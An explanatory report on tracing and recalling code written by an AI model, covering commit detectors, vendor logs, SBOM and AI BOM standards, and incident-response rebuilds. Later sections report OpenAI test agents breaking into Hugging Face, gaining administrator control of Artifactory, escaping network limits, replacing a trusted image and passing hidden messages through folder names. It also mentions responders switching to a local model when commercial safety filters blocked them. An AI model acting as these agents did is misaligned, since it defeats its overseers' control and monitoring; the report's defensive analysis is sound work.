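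The two most relevant kinds of detector are based on XGBoost and TF-IDF. The XGBoost detector combines many small decision trees and uses 32 measurements, such as the length of the commit message and the share of lines that were additions. The TF-IDF detector uses the words and code fragments in a commit, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere.

The researchers scored the detectors by ROC AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. XGBoost reached 0.792 and TF-IDF reached 0.859, so TF-IDF would rank about 86 in 100 such pairs correctly.

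### What that means for 100,000 commits

AUC compares pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, but an investigator receives a mixture. Only 5.9% of the commits in the test set came from agents, which makes a respectable AUC much less useful. Precision is the share of flagged commits that came from an agent, and recall, in this statistical sense, is the share of agents' commits that the detector flagged. At the cut-off the researchers chose in advance, the TF-IDF detector had a precision of 0.332, the highest on the full test set, and a recall of 0.497.

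For 100,000 commits with the same mix, those rates give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 2,932 | 2,968 | 5,900 |
| Human commits | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| Total | 8,832 | 91,168 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 8,832 commits, but agents made only 2,932 of them. It misses the other 2,968 agent commits. It wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but there are so many human commits that these false flags outnumber the correct ones two to one.

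At a company where agents do most of the work, the problem is instead the commits that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose agents made 80,000 of the 100,000 commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same. About 97% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss about 40,000 agent commits, and about two thirds of the unflagged commits would be AI-written. A manager therefore couldn't use the detector to decide which code was safe to leave out of an audit.

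Some of the 5,900 flags counted as wrong may be correct. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it had no recognised AI label and didn't come from a known bot, so they would have counted unlabelled AI work as human. The true precision could therefore be higher than 0.332. But the agents' commits in the test all originally had labels, and people who hide their use of AI may write their commits differently, which could make unlabelled AI commits harder to identify in practice. The researchers say they don't know the direction of the overall error.

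A more capable AI model didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 worked examples and tested on a smaller sample of 4,000 commits. The researchers estimated that if agents made up 5.9% of commits, only 14.3% of the commits it flagged would be agent-written.

### Why messages reveal more than code

The detectors rely mostly on how agents describe their work. In the typical repository, the median commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, against 10 for a person's. Agents' changes also tended to be somewhat larger. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 XGBoost reached with all 32 measurements. Without the message measurements, XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.645. Removing any other group of measurements hardly changed it.

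The researchers matched each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, with a message and change of roughly the same size. With this matching, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Using only the code, TF-IDF's AUC was 0.533, which is close to guessing. Copilot was somewhat easier to recognise from its messages, but hardly any easier from its code.

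Ghaleb reached much the same conclusion using a different method. His system, AgenTag, tries to identify the agent behind a pull request, and adding the code to the descriptions and commit messages barely helped. Four ways of representing the code all did poorly. In contrast, earlier research found that human programmers can be identified by their coding style.

Long commit messages are an agent's default, which anyone can change, whereas a watermark would be embedded on purpose by the model's maker. A developer can tell an agent to keep its messages short, and a squash merge may discard them altogether. Code that someone copied into the repository from a chat window never had an agent's message. In all these cases the detector lacks its best evidence, even though the code is the same.

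People's commits are also becoming more like agents'. Between the first and last periods in the study, human commit messages grew longer and human changes touched more lines per file. A detector separated agent commits from human ones with an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits were from 2023 and 2024, and 0.792 when they were recent. Recent commits may be harder to tell apart because people have changed how they work, or because more of the "human" commits contain unlabelled AI work.

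### New agents and later months

A recall may involve an agent that no detector has been trained to recognise. To test detectors in this situation, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent out of training at a time, along with every repository where it appeared. With Claude Code left out, TF-IDF's AUC on its commits was 0.524, barely better than guessing. XGBoost's was 0.702, because long messages and large changes are partly common to different agents. But with a cut-off chosen for the agents in its training data, XGBoost flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. An investigator who saw so few flags might wrongly conclude that nobody had used the agent.

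The results for less common agents were better, with AUCs of at least 0.893 for XGBoost, but they come from 1,160 commits by Cursor, 313 by Jules and just 75 by Devin.

Detectors can also go out of date. A TF-IDF detector trained on data from June 2025 scored 0.733 on Claude Code's commits in July 2025 and 0.631 in August 2026. Training it on data up to July 2026 raised the August score to 0.801. For Copilot, the score of an XGBoost detector trained on data from June 2025 fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August without retraining, probably because the text accompanying Copilot's commits changed. The share of commits with an "Initial plan" line, which is characteristic of Copilot, fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later rose again. In a recall that covers three years, a detector trained on last month's commits may therefore do badly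 on earlier ones, and the investigator would need labelled examples from each period to find out.

### Using a detector in a recall

If an organisation wants to remove everything one model wrote, the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested could at best give it a list of probable AI work from every source, because they don't identify the agent, let alone the model. In the example above, deleting everything on that list would remove twice as many human commits as agent commits and leave half of the agents' commits in place.

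AgenTag does try to name the agent, and its headline results look much better. Ghaleb reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 for telling five agents apart. But that average gives most weight to Codex, which supplied 65% of the agents' pull requests. The score for Claude Code was 0.56, after Ghaleb removed the trailers and other explicit labels. AgenTag also scored 0.89 at separating AI pull requests from human ones, on a balanced measure that doesn't show how many false alarms to expect when agents are rare. Pull requests usually contain more text than single commits, which may partly explain the better results. Neither system can tell two versions of the same model apart.

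Detectors are more useful for triage, when a team can read only some of the code and must decide where to start. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% came from agents. In a set of 100,000 commits, a team that read those 1,000 would find about 316 by agents, compared with about 59 in a random selection of the same size. This saves time if the aim is to collect examples of AI work and see what is wrong with them. It is a poor way to look for sabotage, because a high score mostly reflects a long message and a large change, neither of which makes a commit dangerous. A small malicious change with a five-word message would be near the bottom of the list. If the fault has a known pattern, searching for that pattern directly is still better.

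No detector can prove that a file contains no AI work. In the 100,000-commit example, a randomly chosen commit has a 5.9% chance of being an agent's, which falls to about 3.3% if the detector doesn't flag it. But a file can have many commits. If a file had 20 unflagged commits, each with an independent 3.3% chance of being an agent's, there would be a nearly 50% chance that an agent had made at least one. Real commits aren't independent, since some projects use agents constantly and others hardly at all, so the true figure for a particular file could be much lower or higher.

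Human judgement also doesn't settle whether unlabelled code was written by AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no AI label on its commits. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the public record shows who was right.

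A file's age is the best evidence that it contains no AI work. GitHub first previewed Copilot on June 29, 2021, and Horikawa and colleagues treat earlier commits as predating the era of AI coding assistants. If every line of a file dates from before then, AI is very unlikely to have written any of it. Git takes its dates from the computer that makes the commit, so the investigator should confirm them with a release or archived copy from the time.

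### Vendor logs, bills and telemetry

The company that runs a model may have kept a record of what the model produced, which would be better evidence than the code itself. None of the studies above tried to match such records to commits, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a large scale.

Matching code against the AI vendor's logs could work very well in a small case. Suppose the invoicing shop asks its vendor for the logs from May and finds that a session under Priya's account returned the line `total = round(price * 1.2, 2)` seven minutes before she committed the same line. Two people could write such a short line independently, so the time and the account matter as much as the text. Together, all three are much stronger evidence than the length of a message. The log may also include the model version. If Priya had reworked the line before committing it, an exact search would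 fail, but the shop would still know that she had been using the agent on that task.

For a three-year recall, most of these logs will probably be gone. Vendors have often promised in their standard business terms to delete prompts and outputs within about a month, and some customers arrange for the vendor to store nothing. The terms differ between products and change over time, so an investigator needs the ones that applied when the agent did the work. Customers often want quick deletion because prompts, like session logs, can contain sensitive data.

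Billing records tend to last longer, because companies generally have to keep invoices for several years for tax purposes, but they contain much less. A bill for metered use may show which account used which model in a given month, while a subscription bill may show only the number of users. If the shop first paid for model 4.2 in April, its earlier commits are unlikely to contain that model's work, although someone could have used a free trial or a personal account before then.

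Editor telemetry, the usage data that a coding tool sends back to its maker, can be more specific. It may count how many suggestions each developer accepted or how many lines an agent added each day. If Priya accepted 400 AI-written lines on a day when she committed 420, an auditor should probably read the whole day's work. But many tools give customers only totals, and users can often switch telemetry off. The counts also don't show whether Priya later deleted the lines she accepted.

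The customer's own systems may fill some of the gaps. Some customers send all their AI requests through a gateway, a server that can log each request and response and keep the logs for as long as the customer chooses. Backups of developers' laptops may hold session logs that the coding tools have since deleted. Some of this evidence may disappear during the investigation, so the customer should suspend automatic deletion and ask its vendors to preserve their records before analysing any code. It should also export usage reports before closing the suspect agent's accounts, in case it loses access to them.

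A log that matches a commit is good evidence that an agent wrote it, but the absence of a match proves little. The vendor may have deleted the record, or the developer may have used a personal account, another company's tool or a model running on their own computer.

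## Can a software bill of materials say what an AI wrote?

A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, normally doesn't show what an AI wrote. Neither of the two main formats appears to have a dedicated field for AI authorship. An organisation can add this information itself, but it will be no more complete than the organisation's commit labels. Adding it may still help with a recall. A label or a vendor's log only identifies the commit, but a recall has to find every product that contains that commit, and SBOMs make this kind of search quick.

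### What an SBOM lists

If the invoicing shop sells its program to other companies, its SBOM might have this entry for the package that prints invoices as PDFs:

```
Component:   pdf-printer
Version:     2.8
Producer:    Example PDF Project
Licence:     MIT
Identifier:  pkg:pypi/pdf-printer@2.8
Hash:        SHA-256, 9f2c...
Needed by:   Invoicing program 5.0
```

The hash is a fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Any packages the PDF package needs get their own entries.

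Now suppose researchers find a flaw in version 2.8. A company with SBOMs for all 300 of its programs can search them for the package and list the affected programs within minutes. Without SBOMs, its staff have to ask every team and supplier, as many did in 2021 after the discovery of a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. A good SBOM can also show that a product is unaffected. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, says a recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component.

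Recalling one model's work needs the same kind of search. One reason to record AI use, according to *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), is to help find other faults with a similar cause. But while the PDF package has a name and version number that everyone uses, a model's code has neither and is scattered through components that people named for other reasons.

### What an AI BOM adds

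An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends an SBOM to the models and datasets that an AI system uses. SPDX, a format developed under the Linux Foundation, gained this extension with version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group with more than 90 participants considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36. The fields for a model include its version, licence, training and known limitations, and those for a dataset include its origin, size, and any biases or sensitive data.

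The other main format, CycloneDX, comes from the security foundation OWASP. It added a machine learning bill of materials in version 1.5. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which also covers machine learning models.

An AI BOM records the models that a product contains or calls, which are often different from the models that wrote its code. Suppose the shop's program uses a small model to read scanned receipts, and a coding agent running model 4.2 wrote the code around it. The AI BOM lists the receipt model but not model 4.2, because the program doesn't use model 4.2 when it runs. An AI BOM for a calculator with no AI features would list no models, even if an agent had written all of the code.

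### Looking for an authorship field

The createdBy field in SPDX identifies who made the SBOM, not who wrote the code. In comments to CISA, SPDX (2025) explained that this field must contain an "Agent", which can be a person, an organisation or a software tool. Another SPDX property, originatedBy, records the source of a component. The shop could name its coding agent there, but anyone else reading the SBOM would expect to find a company or project.

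CycloneDX also has features that come close to recording what an AI wrote. Version 1.7 introduced citations, which CycloneDX describes as a way to declare where information came from and who is responsible for it. Citations again concern the contents of the SBOM. The pedigree section comes closer because it can list commits with their authors and messages, which could include an Assisted-by line. However, it is meant to show how a component differs from the one it was derived from, and few people would use it to list a product's entire history.

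The newest versions of SPDX and CycloneDX still don't seem to record which files an AI wrote. SPDX published a release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026 and had not announced a final version by early September. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new sections for hardware, services, safety and operations, and an increase in relationship types from 59 to 76, but mentions no field for AI authorship. CycloneDX 2.0 is due in autumn 2026. According to its announcement, it can record what a coding agent may do, which tools the agent may call, where it needs human approval, and what the finished system does. That could help an auditor work out which systems a suspect agent was able to change, but the announcement mentions no field for which agent or model wrote a file. The final versions of both formats could still include such a field.

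### Ways to add authorship

The simplest way to record authorship in an SBOM is an annotation, a comment attached to a file or package. The shop could write "Model 4.2 wrote the rounding function in May". A person can easily read this, but a search will work only if everyone uses the same wording.

A relationship is easier to search. SPDX has a relationship type called usesTool, which links an item to another that it uses as a tool and can record that the use happened during development. The shop could create one entry for model 4.2 and link every file the model worked on to it. SPDX can also describe a range of lines within a file, which would keep Priya's tax rate separate from the agent's rounding. But this use of usesTool is improvised, so another company's software might treat model 4.2 like a compiler or ignore the link.

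An attestation, which is a signed statement about how an artifact was made or checked, can also record authorship. The open-source framework in-toto provides a standard structure for these statements. Each one identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it, and the signature shows who made the claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the claim should record about a build, including the source code and settings used. At SLSA's higher levels, the build service signs the statement, so a developer can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

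SLSA's source track applies the same approach to the step before the build. At its higher levels, the system hosting the code must protect the history, issue signed records of how each version came about, and enforce review by two people. These requirements cover who approved a change and whether anyone tampered with the history, but not which tool wrote the change, so a company would have to add that.

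Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* shows how to record the use of AI tools at build time. When a developer commits, a script adds an Assisted-by line if the developer's settings name an agent. During the build, another script collects these lines in a custom field of the SLSA record, which the build service signs with its own identity. Anyone checking the product can then confirm which build produced it and see the list of AI tools.

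The second script has a serious gap because it collects labels only from commits that aren't yet in the main history. Many companies build their releases after merging, when no such commits remain, so the signed record would have an empty list even if an agent had written half the product. The script should collect labels from the release's whole history, or add new ones to the previous release's list.

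As with signed commits, signing a label doesn't make it true. *Attested Delivery* quotes a Microsoft note that supports the complaints about Visual Studio Code in the spring of 2026, confirming that a bug credited Copilot with other tools' completions even when users had disabled AI features. A build service would have signed those false labels along with the true ones. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes signed records for an AI system's data, code and trained weights, and similarly warns that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure".

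### From a commit label to a list of products

Suppose the shop now sells three programs, for invoicing, for tills and for stock control. The agent's rounding line has moved into a shared library called `money`, which the invoicing and till programs both use. The search for products containing code from model 4.2 would depend on these records:

1. The commit has the label `Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2`.
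2. The build service compiles `money` 3.1, collects the labels from the library's history, and signs an attestation that includes the model's name and the library's hash.
3. The SBOM for `money` 3.1 links the library to an entry for model 4.2.
4. The SBOMs for invoicing 5.0 and till 2.2 both list `money` 3.1 with the same hash.

A search of these records has two parts, shown here in plain words instead of a real query language:

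```
components = everything linked to "ExampleAgent:model-4.2"
products   = every product that needs one of those components,
             directly or through another component
```

The first part finds `money` 3.1, and the second finds invoicing 5.0 and till 2.2. The stock program isn't in the results, either because it contains nothing from model 4.2 or because a record is missing. The search can go wrong at several points:

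| Where | What goes wrong | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Nobody adds a label, or the label says only "LLM" | Misses the code |
| Merge | A squash merge drops the label | Misses the code |
| Build | The script collects labels only from recent commits | Misses older work |
| SBOM | The tool that makes it leaves out the link to the model | Misses the component |
| Naming | Teams write the model's name in different ways | Misses some components |
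| Later edits | Someone has replaced the agent's lines | Returns code the model no longer has a part in |
| Customers | Some still run a release from before the records began | Misses those installations |
| Outside packages | The producer kept no record of AI use | Misses the package |

If each of the first five stages kept 90% of the labels that reached it, only 59% would be left for the search.

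Outside packages are probably the largest gap, because the shop can't close it by improving its own habits. If the PDF package is open source and its developers label their commits, the shop can search the history itself, but many projects don't label theirs. With a closed-source package, the shop has to ask the supplier, who may have bought parts of it from someone else.

CISA has a general rule that whoever makes an SBOM should state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. If the shop applied this rule to authorship, it would write "unknown" beside the PDF package, and nobody could mistake a missing label for evidence that a person wrote the package.

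Complete records would cause a different problem, because the search could return almost everything. Suppose model 4.2 made 5% of all commits, spread evenly, and a typical component has 50 commits. About 92% of components would then contain at least one commit from the model. A list of nearly every product would do little to help a team decide where to start.

It might be better for most companies to keep authorship in the repository and use the SBOM only to connect each product to its source. CISA allows an SBOM to include a commit hash, which is git's identifier for a commit, among a component's identifiers. If the SBOM for `money` 3.1 includes the hash of the commit that release was built from, the shop can search that commit's history for model 4.2 and check whether the lines are still there. If it learns in August that another commit was the agent's work, it can correct one record instead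 of reissuing the SBOM for every affected release. But customers can't do this search unless they have access to the source code.

### What governments require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices, to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but they don't have to publish it. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so the shop would have to list the PDF package but not that package's own dependencies. As originally adopted, the Act's main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

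In the US, the July 2026 minimum elements replaced a list from 2021. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* notes that they increased the number of data fields from seven to 17 but created no new legal duty. Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself and eight describe the components. None of them records AI authorship. "SBOM Tool Name" records the tool that generated the SBOM, and "Component Producer" can contain only one organisation, so the shop would be listed as the producer of `money` even if an agent had written all of it.

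Other official documents concern AI systems as products. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a separate list of elements for AI systems. The EU's AI Act also requires technical documentation of a system's software components and training data, though not in the form of an AI BOM. Neither document covers ordinary software that an AI wrote, such as an accounting program.

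None of these measures requires a company to record which AI wrote its code. A customer could still ask for it in a contract.

### Why firms do or don't produce AI BOMs

Companies that struggle to document the AI inside their products may be even slower to document the AI that wrote those products. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) try to explain why AI BOMs are still uncommon. They want governments and customers to encourage wider use, so the memo isn't neutral, but they are frank about the obstacles.

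The main problem with AI BOMs is that nobody has agreed on what they must contain. The G7 document lists 48 "minimum elements" but says they aren't mandatory. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in differently. Customers therefore don't know what to ask for, and toolmakers don't know what to build. Incentives are also weak, and many of the largest model makers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the training data fields anyway and have suppliers mark them as unknown when necessary.

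Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AI BOMs internally, partly as good practice and possibly because it expects governments to require them. Several companies sell tools or services for creating them. In an article for the industry group SAFECode, Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft lists incident response as one of the most common uses of AI BOMs, but says the tools for collecting the information automatically are underdeveloped. She says the record for a closed-source model may contain little more than the vendor's name, the model's version and a file hash.

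That would be a poor record for someone investigating training data, but the vendor's name and model version are most of what an authorship record needs. The shop can record that model 4.2 wrote the rounding line without knowing how the model was trained, so trade secrets are much less of an obstacle to recording authorship. The lack of agreement and weak demand remain, and may be worse, because customers have no standard field to ask suppliers to fill in.

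Friedman and Leiserson suggest that customers and regulators could start without waiting for a standard, by requiring a company to know what is in its products and to answer questions about particular components, but letting it choose how. The payment card industry offers a precedent. Its security standard requires an inventory of custom software and the outside components in it but doesn't dictate a format. A customer could extend this to authorship by requiring a supplier to identify, within a week of being asked, which of its products contain code from a given model. The supplier would then have a reason to keep labels, vendor logs or both.

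### The objection that the records are costly and soon wrong

Engineers can reasonably object that they already have too many records to maintain. CISA expects a new SBOM for each version of a program, and an online service may change many times a day. CISA accepts that sending out SBOMs this often could overwhelm both the people who make a service and those who run it. A list of AI authors would add to the work, and the company could get it wrong. Customers would also find it hard to check, because CISA left tests of accuracy and completeness out of its minimum elements for an SBOM.

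The work is manageable if the build service creates the records automatically, since most of it is then in the setup. A correct record also stays correct when the program changes. The SBOM for invoicing 5.0 still describes version 5.0 after the shop releases 5.1, and any customer who hasn't updated will need it. Authorship records are particularly stable, because replacing a model doesn't change which lines it wrote. An AI BOM, by contrast, can go out of date without a new build if a vendor replaces the model behind a receipt scanner.

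This reply is much weaker on accuracy, because a build service can easily copy labels but can't check whether they are true or what is missing. If a company had labels on only 10% of its AI-assisted commits, an automatic system would produce signed, up-to-date records that left out the other 90%. Those records could still help the company find some affected products quickly, but they would do harm if a manager treated every other product as safe.

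The effort therefore depends on how much a company tries to record. If it already makes SBOMs, adding a commit hash to each of its own components is a small change to the build. The hash is useful even when the labels are poor, because an investigator who finds a suspect commit another way, perhaps from a vendor's log, can still trace it to the products that contain it. A full list of AI authors in every SBOM would take more work and be harder to correct. Such a list makes most sense for suppliers whose customers can't see the source code.

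## When do incident responders rebuild instead of cleaning up?

Incident responders rebuild a system when they have a clean copy to start from and can't be confident of finding everything an intruder changed. Cleaning up works only if they find every harmful change. Rebuilding replaces the whole suspect system, so they don't need to know everything that was wrong with it.

Even a careful search can miss something. Suppose an intruder made 20 changes to a server, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, they will find all 20 only about 36% of the time. A single missed account or script may let the intruder back in.

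The same reasoning seems to apply to an organisation that no longer trusts an AI system, because labels, detectors and inventories all miss some of what the system wrote. But in the best-known cases, responders rebuilt servers, which are much easier to replace than source code.

### The steps of a rebuild

The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from NIST, the government's standards agency. It sets goals and only partly specifies their order, but for a rebuild those goals amount to about seven steps. Suppose someone breaks into the server that holds the invoicing shop's sales records.

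1. Scope the intrusion. The shop looks for traces of the intruder on the server and on any other machine the intruder might have reached. NIST warns that after a superficial search, an intrusion can continue elsewhere indefinitely.
2. Contain it. The shop disconnects the server so that the intruder can't do more damage or reach other machines.
3. Preserve the evidence. Before wiping anything, the shop copies the server's disk, memory and logs, and records who handled the copies.
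4. Rebuild. The shop wipes the server, installs the operating system and its own program from clean copies, and restores the sales records from a backup. It checks the backup for tampering first.
5. Replace the credentials. A stolen password will work just as well on the new server, so the shop changes every password and key the intruder could have seen.
6. Verify. The shop checks that the restored system is complete and free of known traces of the intrusion, and that it has fixed the weakness that let the intruder in.
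7. Return to service. The shop brings back the most important functions first and keeps watching the server for signs of trouble.

Preserving evidence can delay the rebuild. NIST tells responders to balance a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. If the shop wipes the server on the first day, it can start selling again sooner, but it may destroy the only record of how the intruder got in. The new server could then have the same weakness as the old one.

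NIST says responders can sometimes delete malware, install patches or restore only the affected files instead of doing a full rebuild, and should consider how fast, precise and reliable each option is. If a highly skilled intruder has used methods that responders don't fully understand, NIST says they may even have to replace the hardware.

### SolarWinds and the order to rebuild

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 led the US government to order rebuilding on a large scale. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a backdoor into official Orion updates. The backdoor gave them a possible way into the networks of customers who installed those updates.

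On December 13, 2020, CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* required civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product, at once. After removing the attackers' accounts and other known footholds, agencies had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it "using trusted sources". This could have meant rebuilding much of an agency's network. Agencies also had to reset every password that Orion used or stored.

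CISA replaced that part of the directive 24 days later. The new version required agencies to rebuild the Orion installation itself, with a new operating system and a fresh copy of the program, but no longer required them to rebuild every machine it monitored. If an investigation showed that the backdoor had at most contacted the attackers' servers, the agency could rebuild Orion and use it again. If there was evidence that the attackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them.

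CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told the worst-hit agencies to work out which systems shared logins, cut the network off from the internet, remove known malware, rebuild machines, and reset passwords across the network, in that order. Agencies probably had to wait to rebuild because a partial rebuild could destroy evidence while leaving the attackers in control of other machines or accounts. They also had to plan all this without using any compromised system. Similarly, a company that distrusts its coding agent should not ask that agent to plan or carry out its own removal.

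Under the guidance, an agency should wipe a computer and reinstall everything if attackers altered it, though this may not be necessary if they only read data on it. Where attackers had taken over the accounts that control a whole network, CISA said a full rebuild of the environment was often the safest choice.

CISA expected the eviction to keep an agency's network off the internet for three to five days, but the whole process took much longer. The worst-hit agencies had until July 16, 2021, about seven months after the first directive, to finish, and any agency that couldn't meet that deadline had to submit a plan with a completion date.

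Even a successful rebuild left some risk. The National Security Agency examined the new version of Orion and confirmed that the known malicious code was gone. But CISA pointed out that the attackers had long had access to SolarWinds' build process and Orion's code, so they were probably well placed to find vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, which reinstalling Orion would not remove.

SolarWinds also had to repair the process that had produced the malicious updates. The company told investors in December 2020 that attackers had compromised its build system and that the backdoor was not in its source code repository. This made recovery easier, because SolarWinds could compile a clean version from its existing source code. In 2022 it announced a new build system that compiles each release in several separate, short-lived environments and compares the results. An attacker would have to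 make the same change in every environment to avoid detection.

### Hugging Face replaces whatever is in doubt

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) said it had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing other credentials as a precaution. It published the disclosure on July 16, five days after the agents first ran code on its servers.

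Hugging Face later revealed that it had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to The Register's (2026) report on Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). An image is a stored copy of everything a machine needs to start, including its operating system and programs. The post-mortem, which the industry group published on July 27, attributes the recovery to mass replacement of credentials, AI-assisted analysis and "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that staff replace with a fresh copy instead of modifying.

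Responders rebuilt so much partly because they couldn't reliably tell what was dangerous. The agents had scattered code from a hacking benchmark across the servers, and some of it closely resembled a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. To clean the servers, responders would have had to decide whether each suspicious file was a real rootkit or a harmless leftover from the benchmark, so they rebuilt any system where they had doubts.

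This rule was sensible because Hugging Face had clean images ready. Replacing a healthy server because of a harmless file would waste some time, but if responders had wrongly cleared a rootkit, the intruder could have come back.

Even with rebuilding, Hugging Face still had to find out which credentials the agents had taken and which data they had read. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of days. According to ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*, the Cloud Security Alliance advises checking reconstructed evidence against known-good system images before analysts rely on it, in case an AI made it up.

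The rebuild also depended on Hugging Face's code being clean. The company said it had checked its container images (packaged programs ready to run on a server) and published packages and found no tampering. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that agents had changed a private Hugging Face source repository and opened a draft pull request, which was closed without being merged. Nothing from it reached a release. If the change had been merged unnoticed, new images built from that code would have copied it onto each rebuilt server.

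A clean image is useful only if responders have reason to trust it, and that can be hard to establish. In 2024, for example, the official release files of xz, a widely used compression tool, contained a backdoor.

### OpenAI rebuilds a server and the problem returns

OpenAI rebuilt one of its servers five days before the Hugging Face break-in, and its agents were misusing the new server within two days. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that stores software packages. The agents worked in isolated environments and used it to install packages so that they wouldn't need direct internet access.

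In May, agents began leaving files on the service as notes to one another, using it as an improvised message board. They also found a way to make the service fetch things from the internet for them, and in late June they gained administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two missed chances to act. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, and a security alert on June 27 led responders to the board again, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

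Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised user, plugins that could run commands, and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement was running at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after the security incident was opened.

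Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the replacement service failed on July 6, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the next day. But at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the replacement came online, agents again reached the internet, this time through the new service. They had a new message board that afternoon.

| Problem on the old service | What OpenAI did on July 5 and 6 | What remained or returned |
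|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | The rebuild erased them | Agents could still create folders, and used the folder names as messages |
| A password that many agents shared | Removed it from new work | Some functions needed no password |
| A flaw that gave agents administrator control | Blocked it and told the product's maker | Agents gained control again on July 13 through a different flaw |
| Internet access through the service | Restricted the requests agents could make | Agents found a way around the restrictions |
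| Agents that looked for ways around the rules | Nothing; the tests resumed on July 7 | The same behaviour |

OpenAI followed several of the standard steps. It took the service offline, kept the evidence, revoked credentials and fixed the flaw it knew about. The biggest gap was in scope, because the leaders handling the incident treated a compromised server as the whole problem when the agents using it were also part of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that these leaders didn't yet understand what the message board meant, and that erasing it was only a side effect of the rebuild.

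Replacing the server could not change those agents. The model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. An ordinary intruder has to break back into a rebuilt system, but OpenAI gave these agents access to the new service because they needed it for their work.

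The response became much broader after July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and eventually removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. OpenAI also shut down the family of models involved and locked away their weights, the files that store what a model learned in training. On July 29, it found one more version of the model still running.

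Rebuilding has to include stored files and keys, as one discovery from this stage shows. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to create new administrator credentials. The files alone were enough for others to regain control, without a hidden program left running. If OpenAI had reinstalled the software but kept those files and the same keys, the agents could have done this again.

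OpenAI also found that agents had replaced a trusted image in Artifactory's store with one of their own. It found no evidence that any machine had run the replacement. But someone who rebuilt a test machine from that store could have installed the replacement under the trusted name.

### Why source code is harder to rebuild

Servers are relatively easy to rebuild because the software on them is a copy. If an intruder tampers with the shop's till, Priya can wipe it, install the invoicing program from a clean image and copy the price list back from a backup, without having to rewrite either. The program and the price list are stored separately, so she can replace one and keep the other.

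The only ready-made replacement for the invoicing program's source code is an earlier version of the same code. The older that version is, the more work the shop loses by going back to it. If someone hijacked the coding agent last Tuesday, the shop can return to Monday's version and redo a few days of work. If the shop has stopped trusting a model it has used for three years, the last version known to be good may be three years old.

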